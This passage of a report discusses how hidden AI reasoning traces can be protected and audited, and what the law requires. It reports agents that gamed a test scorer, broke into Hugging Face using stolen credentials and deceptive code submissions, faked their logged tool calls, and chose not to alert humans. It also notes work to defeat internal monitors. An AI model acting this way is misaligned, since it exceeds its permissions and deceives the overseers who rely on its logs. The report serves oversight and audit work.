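The most thorough fix that Panfilov and colleagues discuss is for the provider to keep the trace and give the customer only a random identifier. Someone who finds the identifier in a public log then has no encrypted text to attack. OpenAI already keeps reasoning on its own servers for customers who let it store their conversations. The drawback is that the provider has to maintain a large database and a more complicated service.

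Keeping the readable trace only with the provider is convenient for an auditor if the provider cooperates, since the trace is in one place. But the developer has no copy, so if the provider deletes or edits the trace, there is nothing to compare it with. The method is also incompatible with zero data retention.

### Tying a block to its context

A provider can instead put information about the block's origin in the header, where the authentication tag protects it. The simplest version adds the customer's account number. When a block comes back, the server compares that number with the account making the request and rejects the block if they differ. This check needs no database, and it would stop a stranger from using blocks copied from someone else's published log. It would also stop an auditor from using those blocks without the developer's cooperation or a separate channel to the provider.

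Tying a block to its conversation is harder, because customers have good reasons to change conversations. They try two continuations from the same point, replace old messages with a summary to save space (known as compaction), or move to a cheaper model. Panfilov and colleagues propose a chain of hashes that is meant to survive these changes. In slightly simplified notation, the header of block n + 1 would contain

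aₙ₊₁ = H(user ‖ session ‖ H(rₙ ‖ salt₂) ‖ salt₁)

Here H is the hash function, rₙ is the reasoning in the previous block, ‖ joins texts end to end, and the salts are extra values mixed in before hashing. If someone moves the block to another account or conversation, or puts a different block before it, the hash no longer matches.

Compaction is still a problem because removing a block from the middle breaks the chain after it. The researchers suggest a Merkle tree, the structure that the CoIn billing audit uses to combine many hashes into one, called the root. If a conversation has eight blocks and the customer drops the first four, the provider needs only one hash in place of those four to check the rest against the original root. This lets the provider prove the order of the remaining blocks with little overhead, but it can't recover the dropped ones.

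The proposal does not stop an attacker who replays a whole conversation in its original order and then asks the model to copy out its reasoning. But the attacker needs the full conversation, which makes the attack slower and easier to spot. Another proposed rule is that a server should never accept the same block twice. Taken literally, this rule would reject ordinary conversations, because the customer resends earlier blocks with every request. It would also require the provider to remember which blocks it had seen, which the encrypted design was meant to avoid.

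### What Anthropic and OpenAI adopted

Anthropic introduced its version with Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes one check that the current model may read the block and another that everything before the block, including the instructions and the list of tools, has stayed the same since the model wrote it. If anything has changed, that block and all later ones become invalid, and the service either returns an error or drops them, depending on the developer's choice.

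The model check applies to every account. Anthropic enforces the second check by default only for accounts created since 31 August 2026, and older accounts can opt in. Mythos 5.1 does not run the second check.

A developer can generally pass reasoning to a newer or stronger model, but not to an older or weaker one. Suppose the developer starts the login repair on Fable 5.1 and sends one routine step to Opus 5.5, which can't read Fable's reasoning blocks. The service removes the blocks for that step, so Opus works without the earlier reasoning. The blocks stay in the developer's files, and Fable can read them again if the next step goes back to it.

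By default, the service doesn't report that it removed the blocks. Someone reading a log of what the developer sent could then wrongly conclude that Opus had read Fable's reasoning before it changed the expiry. A beta setting makes the service list each block it dropped and why. Anyone who wants a traceable system should turn this on, since it lets auditors see what the model received without revealing anything the provider wants to keep secret.

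Many common practices break the second check. Anthropic lists rebuilding the instructions, shortening old tool results, re-encoding images, adding or removing tools, and summarising old messages on the developer's side while keeping recent reasoning. It advises developers to add to the conversation without editing what is already there, which is also how they should keep a log. Anthropic's own compaction feature avoids the problem because the check then starts from the latest summary. But developers can no longer use the blocks to verify anything before that summary, so they have to keep the original messages separately.

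Developers can also use the check as a rough test of an old log. They can resend a saved conversation to a model that runs the check and ask for an error if anything differs. An error means that something before a reasoning block has changed. The test doesn't cover the agent's final answer unless the conversation continued, because each block covers only what came before it. Developers also have to trust the server's result.

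OpenAI made a similar change with GPT-6.2, released on 17 November 2026. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that the service now also drops reasoning when a developer edits earlier history. If a developer edits the third message, for example, the service discards the reasoning that came after it. Older OpenAI models can't read the new models' reasoning, according to IT之家.

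Shortening a tool result or replacing old messages with a summary counts as an edit. OpenAI suggests leaving the original instruction unchanged and adding a new one that overrides it. When the service drops reasoning, answers may get worse, and the model may repeat its work and use extra tokens, which the developer pays for.

Panfilov and colleagues proposed a chain in which each block refers only to the previous one. Both companies chose a stricter link to the conversation, which closes more routes for extraction but interferes more with honest customers. Tom's Hardware reports that when OpenAI described its repairs in September, it still had to extend them to partner-hosted versions of its models and needed further checks against attacks through tool outputs.

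### Revoking blocks, retiring keys and deleting reasoning

A provider that notices a suspicious replay could revoke the block involved. For blocks already in public logs, the only remedy Panfilov and colleagues see is to retire the old keys and refuse every block that depends on them. Paused work would then lose its reasoning, so they suggest a transition period in which customers can prove their identity and have archived blocks re-encrypted under the new design.

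If the provider destroys a retired key, the developer's year-old blocks become permanently unreadable, even to auditors. If the provider keeps the key offline, it can still decrypt a block for an auditor, but someone might steal the key or a court might order its use. A provider that promises auditable reasoning therefore needs to say how long it keeps both its keys and its data. Re-encrypting old blocks changes them, so a careful developer would keep the originals alongside the replacements.

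The last option is to delete the reasoning after each turn. Attackers then can't steal it, but auditors can't read it either. Panfilov and colleagues note that some of Alibaba's Qwen models have a setting for this.

| Repair | Who can read the reasoning later | What breaks | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the trace on the server and give the customer an identifier | The provider, while it stores the trace | Zero data retention | In use at OpenAI for customers whose data it stores |
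| Tie the block to its context | The provider, if the customer kept the block | Some model switches, edits and compaction by the customer | In use at Anthropic and OpenAI on recent models |
| Revoke blocks or retire keys | The provider, if it kept the old key | Paused work that depends on old blocks | Proposed by Panfilov and colleagues |
| Delete reasoning after each turn | Nobody | Continuity between turns, and any later audit | Optional at several providers |

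### Checking the provider's own record

The checks that Anthropic and OpenAI adopted run on the companies' own servers. These checks protect the provider against customers and strangers, but an auditor investigating the provider needs evidence the provider could not have altered.

A signed response is the simplest kind. The provider signs a statement containing the answer, the model's name, the time and a hash of the request, and anyone can check the signature with the provider's public key. If the answer passes through a broker, the customer can tell whether the broker altered it. The signature does not prove that the statement is true, because a provider can sign a false one. If Moonshot passed off Claude's replies as Kimi's, as Anthropic alleges, it could have signed them as Kimi's too. But the customer would have had proof of what Moonshot claimed, which is useful in a dispute.

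A signature on the answer leaves out the hidden reasoning. To cover it without revealing it, the provider can use a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. In the login example, it would go as follows:

1. On 1 December 2026, the provider assembles a record R with the request, the model version, the full trace, the tool call, the answer and the time.
2. It picks a random 256-bit number s and computes c = H(s ‖ R), using a hash function such as SHA-256, whose output is 32 bytes long.
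3. It signs c and sends it to the developer with the answer. The developer stores c and learns nothing about the trace from it.
4. On 1 December 2027, the provider gives s and R to an auditor in confidence. The auditor computes H(s ‖ R) and compares the result with the developer's copy of c.

The random number prevents anyone from identifying the trace by guessing. Without it, someone who suspected the trace was one of a million likely texts could hash each one and look for a match.

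If the original trace contained the sentence "the expiry may be there for security" and the provider removed it in the summer of 2027, the hash would no longer match. To hide the change, the provider would have had to prepare two versions with the same hash before sending c, which for SHA-256 takes around 2¹²⁸ attempts, far more than any computer could make.

The encrypted block is not a safe substitute for this hash. With GCM and similar methods, someone who chooses the keys can build a block that decrypts to one text under one key and a different text under another. A provider that built such a block could give the auditor the key that produces the harmless text.

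A match proves that the provider had fixed this exact record by the time the developer received c, but not that the model wrote the trace. The provider could have had a second model clean up the text and then committed to the clean version. CoIn has the same weakness. A commitment also cannot force the provider to reveal the record. If the provider says it has lost the record, the auditor knows only that one existed.

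Commitments can also help a provider withhold hazardous details while showing an auditor other parts of a trace. Suppose the provider divides a trace into 1,024 passages, hashes each with its own random number, and arranges the hashes in a Merkle tree. It can then show the auditor one passage along with ten other hashes (320 bytes), which are enough to recompute the root. The provider could withhold a passage about a software flaw, and the auditor would still see that the passage exists and where it belongs.

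### Public logs and attested hardware

The developer may also want to hide an incident. If an agent leaked customers' passwords, both companies could agree to replace the original commitment with a new, backdated one. To prevent this, the provider can add each commitment to an append-only log built as a Merkle tree and regularly publish the tree's root. Changing an entry later would produce a different root, so outsiders who kept copies of the original root could detect the change. Web browsers rely on similar logs to detect falsely issued website certificates.

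With about a million requests a day, proving that one of them is in such a log would take only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. A dishonest operator could show different roots to different people, so independent parties have to compare the roots they receive. An operator could also leave a request out, and only the developer, who holds the signed commitment, could notice.

None of this establishes that the model produced the trace. Attested hardware, which TokenProv can use as evidence that bills are accurate, comes closer. The chip's signed statement can cover the model weights and the software, and the chip's maker certifies the signing key. If the statement includes the hash of the trace, the auditor can connect the trace to a particular model and program. The auditor then has to examine the program, because one that cleans up traces before hashing them would produce an equally valid statement.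 The auditor also has to trust the chip's maker and accept that the provider has physical control of the machines. A large model runs on many chips, and all of them would need this protection.

An authentic trace may still not explain what the model did. If the trace omits a hint that influenced the model, attested hardware will still correctly certify it as genuine. An auditor can combine a verified trace with the action log and new experiments on the same model, but no cryptographic method can show that the written reasons were the real ones.

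Much of this technology exists, though mostly for other purposes. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, uses attested servers and a public log of their software to assure users that Apple does not keep their data. TokenProv, which researchers have built and tested, issues signed receipts for bills but does not let an auditor read the reasoning. A provider could include a commitment to the trace in each receipt, which would add 32 bytes per request, plus storage for the trace itself.

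### Retention for audit and zero data retention

A commitment is useless to an auditor if nobody keeps the text. Zero data retention exists because some customers, such as hospitals and law firms, don't want their provider to hold confidential material that a thief could steal or a court could demand, but an auditor would need that same material to check an output a year later.

Encrypted blocks partly solve this problem. The developer keeps the block and the provider keeps the key, so neither can read the reasoning without the other, and an auditor needs help from both. The provider could put the random number s inside the encrypted block and store only the hash c. It would then hold no readable content but could still prove a year later that the decrypted record was the original. If the developer deleted the block, the remaining hash would reveal practically nothing about the text.

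The developer can also destroy the evidence by deleting the block, and the provider can do so by destroying the key. Where the law requires a company to keep logs for a minimum period, that duty would have to cover both the block and the key. A contract could require the same for customers not covered by such laws.

Separate keys would make deletion more precise. If someone asks a provider to erase their personal data, the provider may have to delete whole encrypted blocks, along with any copies in backups. If each conversation had its own random key, the provider could destroy that key and make every copy unreadable, including any already published. This doesn't work if the provider calculates each key from one master key, because it could recreate a destroyed key. Storing millions of separate keys costs more than storing one, but far less than storing the traces. The provider would also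 have to record when it destroyed each key and at whose request, so that an auditor could distinguish a privacy deletion from an attempt to hide an incident.

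## What outside auditors are shown and what the law requires

A provider can store every reasoning trace and still refuse to show any to an auditor. So far, auditors have read hidden reasoning only when a provider agreed, mostly on terms the provider set. The European Union and several American states now regulate advanced AI, but their laws contain almost nothing about reasoning.

### What each level of access can establish

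*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than the ability to send questions and read answers. Answers show only how a system handled the inputs the auditor tried. An auditor with access to the model's internals (its weights and the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) can search for failures more directly, or briefly retrain the model to find out what its safety training conceals. The paper also calls for auditors to see how the company built and tested the system.

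*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends answers-only access as the minimum for an informative audit. Such access works on any kind of model, carries less risk than deeper access, and shows how the system would behave in practice. The last advantage has weakened since 2024, because models often identify a situation as a possible test and may then behave differently.

Reasoning traces can help auditors tell whether a model scored low on a test because it could not do the task or because it chose not to. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, an AI review of the model's reasoning helped METR judge that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). The review also found many cases of cheating. METR still relied partly on OpenAI's own answers to a checklist about whether the results could be misleading.

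Even complete access to a finished model may come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model can do serious harm inside the company before its release, and that much depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use. Apollo argues that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do the work, but the incident's timing supports its argument.

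The table applies these levels to the agent that removed the expiry of login tokens.

| What the auditor gets | What the auditor can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Answers and tool calls | What the agent changed, and how often it does the same on similar requests | Whether it recognised the security risk |
| Full reasoning and logs | Whether it wrote about the risk before making the edit | Whether the written reasons were the real ones |
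| Model internals | Whether altering the model's internal computation changes the edit | What the company knew |
| Staff, documents and training records | Whether training rewarded such edits, and whether monitors flagged them | Anything outside the agreed scope |

### What METR learned from hidden reasoning

Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee spent six days at OpenAI's offices in July and August 2026 studying the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the raw reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an unauthorised message board. The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test in which they had to break into software through a specified flaw. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to complete that way.

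OpenAI first described the break-in as an apparent attempt to steal answers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded instead that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them and in solutions or other agents' attempts in 89. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60 percent, and finding solutions or other attempts was the main motive for about 30 percent. METR did not have time to check these classifications closely.

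The reasoning also showed that many agents knew the attack was outside their task. One wrote that it was "outside intended scope" but continued because its own task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, and none did. A record of actions alone would show that no agent alerted a human, but not whether an agent had never thought of doing so or had decided it wasn't its job.

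An auditor could have learned some of this without the hidden reasoning, because the agents discussed the scorer openly on the message board. But in some transcripts the record of actions was false. The agents had developed a way to make the system log one command while it ran another. In one test, the transcript shows a command that should have printed "REAL", followed by the output "SPOOFTEST". The agent noted in its reasoning that the trick had worked. METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent. All the cases it found were small tests, and the preparations were visible in the transcripts, but a more thorough forgery would have been harder to detect.

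METR searched for agents planning to falsify their reasoning too and found none. The agents seem to have assumed that the scorer would not read their reasoning. It was therefore probably a better guide to their intentions in this incident than the logged actions, although an agent can still leave a motive out of its reasoning.

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and most were far too long for three people to read. The investigators used about $400,000 of free computing credits, mostly to have OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol read them. Sol was an awkward choice because copies of it made up about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. It also often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. When one agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocent-looking description, Sol's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR saw no sign that Sol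 was lying, but was not confident it would have noticed.

### Who set the terms of the investigation

OpenAI chose the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July. Its agents had used unauthorised message boards since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked to add. The questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's planned repairs would work. METR also could not run the internal model behind about 95 percent of the agents. OpenAI said it had shut that model down and that its own researchers could not use it either.

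The investigators' experience shows how easily a selection of transcripts can mislead an auditor. On the first visit, OpenAI provided about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test whether these were enough, METR took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and METR could find the agents that wrote only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the set contained about 30 percent of the relevant activity.

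OpenAI then invited the team back and supplied almost 1,200 transcripts, chosen with a simple search that METR could inspect. This time METR matched 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the collection, and found the exact action behind 93 of them. An auditor can use the same method whenever two records of the same events exist. It would not reveal anything a provider had left out of both records, and in this case OpenAI supplied both.

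OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the terms. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property, and METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also redacted details of how it had trained and used the internal model. METR stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. That statement is valuable because readers cannot compare the two versions.

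In comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, users of the online forum LessWrong criticised these terms. One complained that the team was too small and its scope too narrow. Another argued that nobody should call the report independent when OpenAI could redact it and decide whether to invite the investigators back. The criticism of the scope is fair, but OpenAI extended the investigation twice when METR found gaps, and it allowed METR to publish findings embarrassing to the company.

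### Other tests with deeper access

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read their reasoning for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. They also showed METR non-public evidence about how they controlled their agents. METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly start small unauthorised operations but could not make them very hard to shut down. According to METR, each company received a private report and could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but none had editorial control.

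Some auditors also need a model without its usual protections, because filters can hide what it would do if someone got past them. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that it had given the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, model versions with some safeguards removed and let it test with particular protections switched off. The institute also saw the reasoning of the monitors that guard OpenAI's service and reported more than a dozen vulnerabilities. When METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the attack in the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI's cybersecurity filters initially interfered, and OpenAI had to provide access without them.

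### The pledges to host embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a matching pledge the same day. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence", according to Reuters. But Reuters also saw a contract, of a kind the labs already used in some cases, that could bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. At the end of September, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies signed a voluntary White House accord that committed them to independent auditors or evaluators.

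Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business Faculty leading the work. Anthropic pays for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the labs they assess. Accenture has more to lose from a dispute with Anthropic than a non-profit would, though this doesn't prove that it will be lenient.

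On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic's reason for embedding evaluators is that some of the evidence is too sensitive to publish, which is also a common argument for tiered disclosure.

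In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of Altman's pledge because it did not give the assessors employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention the earlier pledge.

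Evaluators have produced some results since September. According to METR, one of its employees and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. METR also published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic and OpenAI have some reason to worry about security, because attackers stole one of METR's access keys earlier in the year. The key was for public models, and METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive.

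Evaluators inside a company also depend on its staff being willing to talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the company dismissed them over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI’s quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Both were lead authors of *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. OpenAI disputes their account. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak, which could make an evaluator's access less useful even if the contract appears to grant broad access.

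Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that evaluators try to verify or disprove each claim a company makes about its safety and publish the outcome. For example, if OpenAI claimed that its monitors read the reasoning of every internal agent, the evaluators could check a random sample of agent sessions. This would give them a definite reason to ask for a trace, but it would not help with risks about which the company had made no claim.

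### Where the law mentions reasoning

The table lists the main rules and how they apply to a hidden reasoning trace. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice is the only one that refers directly to reasoning.

| Rule | Applies from | Must someone record or keep the trace? | Must someone show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | December 2027 or August 2028 | Silent on traces; event logs for at least six months | Silent on traces |
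| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 86 | December 2027 or August 2028 | Silent | No, but users and affected people must get certain explanations |
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | August 2026 for enforcement | Silent | Possibly, if the Commission demands it |
| EU Code of Practice | August 2025, for companies that signed | No general duty to keep customers' traces | Yes, to some evaluators during their own tests |
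| Illinois SB 315 | 2028 for audits | Audit reports only | Possibly, if an auditor reasonably needs it |
| California AB 1405 | 2029 | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | No | No |

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires logging only for high-risk systems. These include AI that screens job applicants or rates people's creditworthiness, and AI that performs a safety function in products such as lifts and medical devices. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the logging duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products. A coding agent repairing a website's login would normally be in neither group, so the Act would not require anyone to log the repair.

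Suppose instead that a bank rates borrowers with a product a software firm built on a hosted model. Article 12 requires the product to be able to record events automatically throughout its life, including events that help people identify risks and monitor how it operates. It doesn't specify whether the model's reasoning counts as an event. A regulator could argue that it does, since the reasoning trace may be the best evidence of why a rating went wrong. The software firm could reply that a log of times, inputs and ratings is enough. The Act lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, and that list doesn't include reasoning.

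Articles 19 and 26 require the software firm and the bank to each keep logs for at least six months, but only logs under their control. This excludes a trace on the model company's servers. An encrypted block is harder to classify, because the bank may hold the file without being able to read it. The text doesn't specify whether such a file counts as under the bank's control, or require the model company to keep the decryption key.

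Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough that the organisation using it can interpret its output. The instructions must also explain, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs. The bank could reasonably complain about a log full of blocks that only the model company can interpret, but the article gives the bank no right to the trace.

When the bank turns down a borrower, Article 86 gives the borrower a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The bank must provide this explanation even though it may never have seen the model's reasoning trace. If it relies on a summary that misdescribes the trace, its explanation will repeat the mistake.

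Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them. Systems already on the market get extra time. A mark shows that a machine produced the text, but not whether a second model rewrote it, so a misleading summary could still comply with the article.

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models, which include the large models behind chatbots and coding agents, could reach much further. It has been able to enforce the rules for these models since 2 August 2026. Article 91 lets it demand a company's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that is not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through the ordinary interface or "further appropriate technical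 means and tools, including source code". That wording doesn't mention a model's reasoning but is broad enough to cover it. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission could use these powers to run a model and read new traces. But neither article requires a provider to have stored old traces, so the Commission could not recover any that the provider had deleted. Article 78 requires officials and experts to protect trade secrets and to request only the data they strictly need. This makes it harder for a provider to argue that showing a trace to the Commission amounts to giving it to a rival.

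### The Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, lets companies show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models. Companies that sign it agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its chains of thought where available, and to a version with the fewest safeguards. A company is exempt from this requirement if it shows that the model is at least as safe as one already assessed.

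This is the clearest commitment to show hidden reasoning in any of these texts, but it covers reasoning the model produces while an evaluator tests it, not the stored traces of customers' sessions. An evaluator could use it to find out how often a model ignores security risks in repairs like the login fix, but the auditor the website owner hired to explain one repair could not use it to demand the original trace.

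Signatories to the Code must also give the European Commission's AI Office samples of inputs and outputs from their own safety tests. They can choose their evaluators using published criteria and impose security conditions, so they keep considerable influence over who sees a model's reasoning.

### Illinois, California and New York

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of advanced AI developers. Under its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), the largest developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify if that is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act and whether its internal controls work.

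The auditor must be able to see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published under the Act, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the audit's result. None of the law firms' accounts mentions reasoning traces. An auditor would have to argue that traces are necessary, and that argument would be strongest when checking a developer's claims about risks from its internal agents. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists those risks among the subjects a developer's safety framework must address.

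Developers must keep the full audit report for as long as they deploy the model and for five years afterwards. They have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. DLA Piper (2026) found no provision that explicitly entitles any state body to the unredacted report. If an auditor quoted part of a trace in the report, the developer would have to keep that quotation, but officials might never see it. The duty to keep the report does not cover the rest of the trace.

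California's AB 1405 takes a different approach by regulating the auditors. The state must set up a public register by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may sell or carry out covered audits. They must avoid conflicts of interest and give the company a signed report, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The final version bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the company only while they are taking part in its audit, whereas an earlier version would have barred them from taking one for 12 months afterwards. The law doesn't give auditors a right to any particular evidence, so a developer and its auditor would settle access to the model's reasoning in their contract.

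New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has much the same structure as the Illinois law and California's earlier law on advanced AI, SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but New York does not require an independent audit. An incident report must include a short, plain description of what happened. If an agent caused the incident, the developer could describe the agent's actions without including any of the reasoning behind them.
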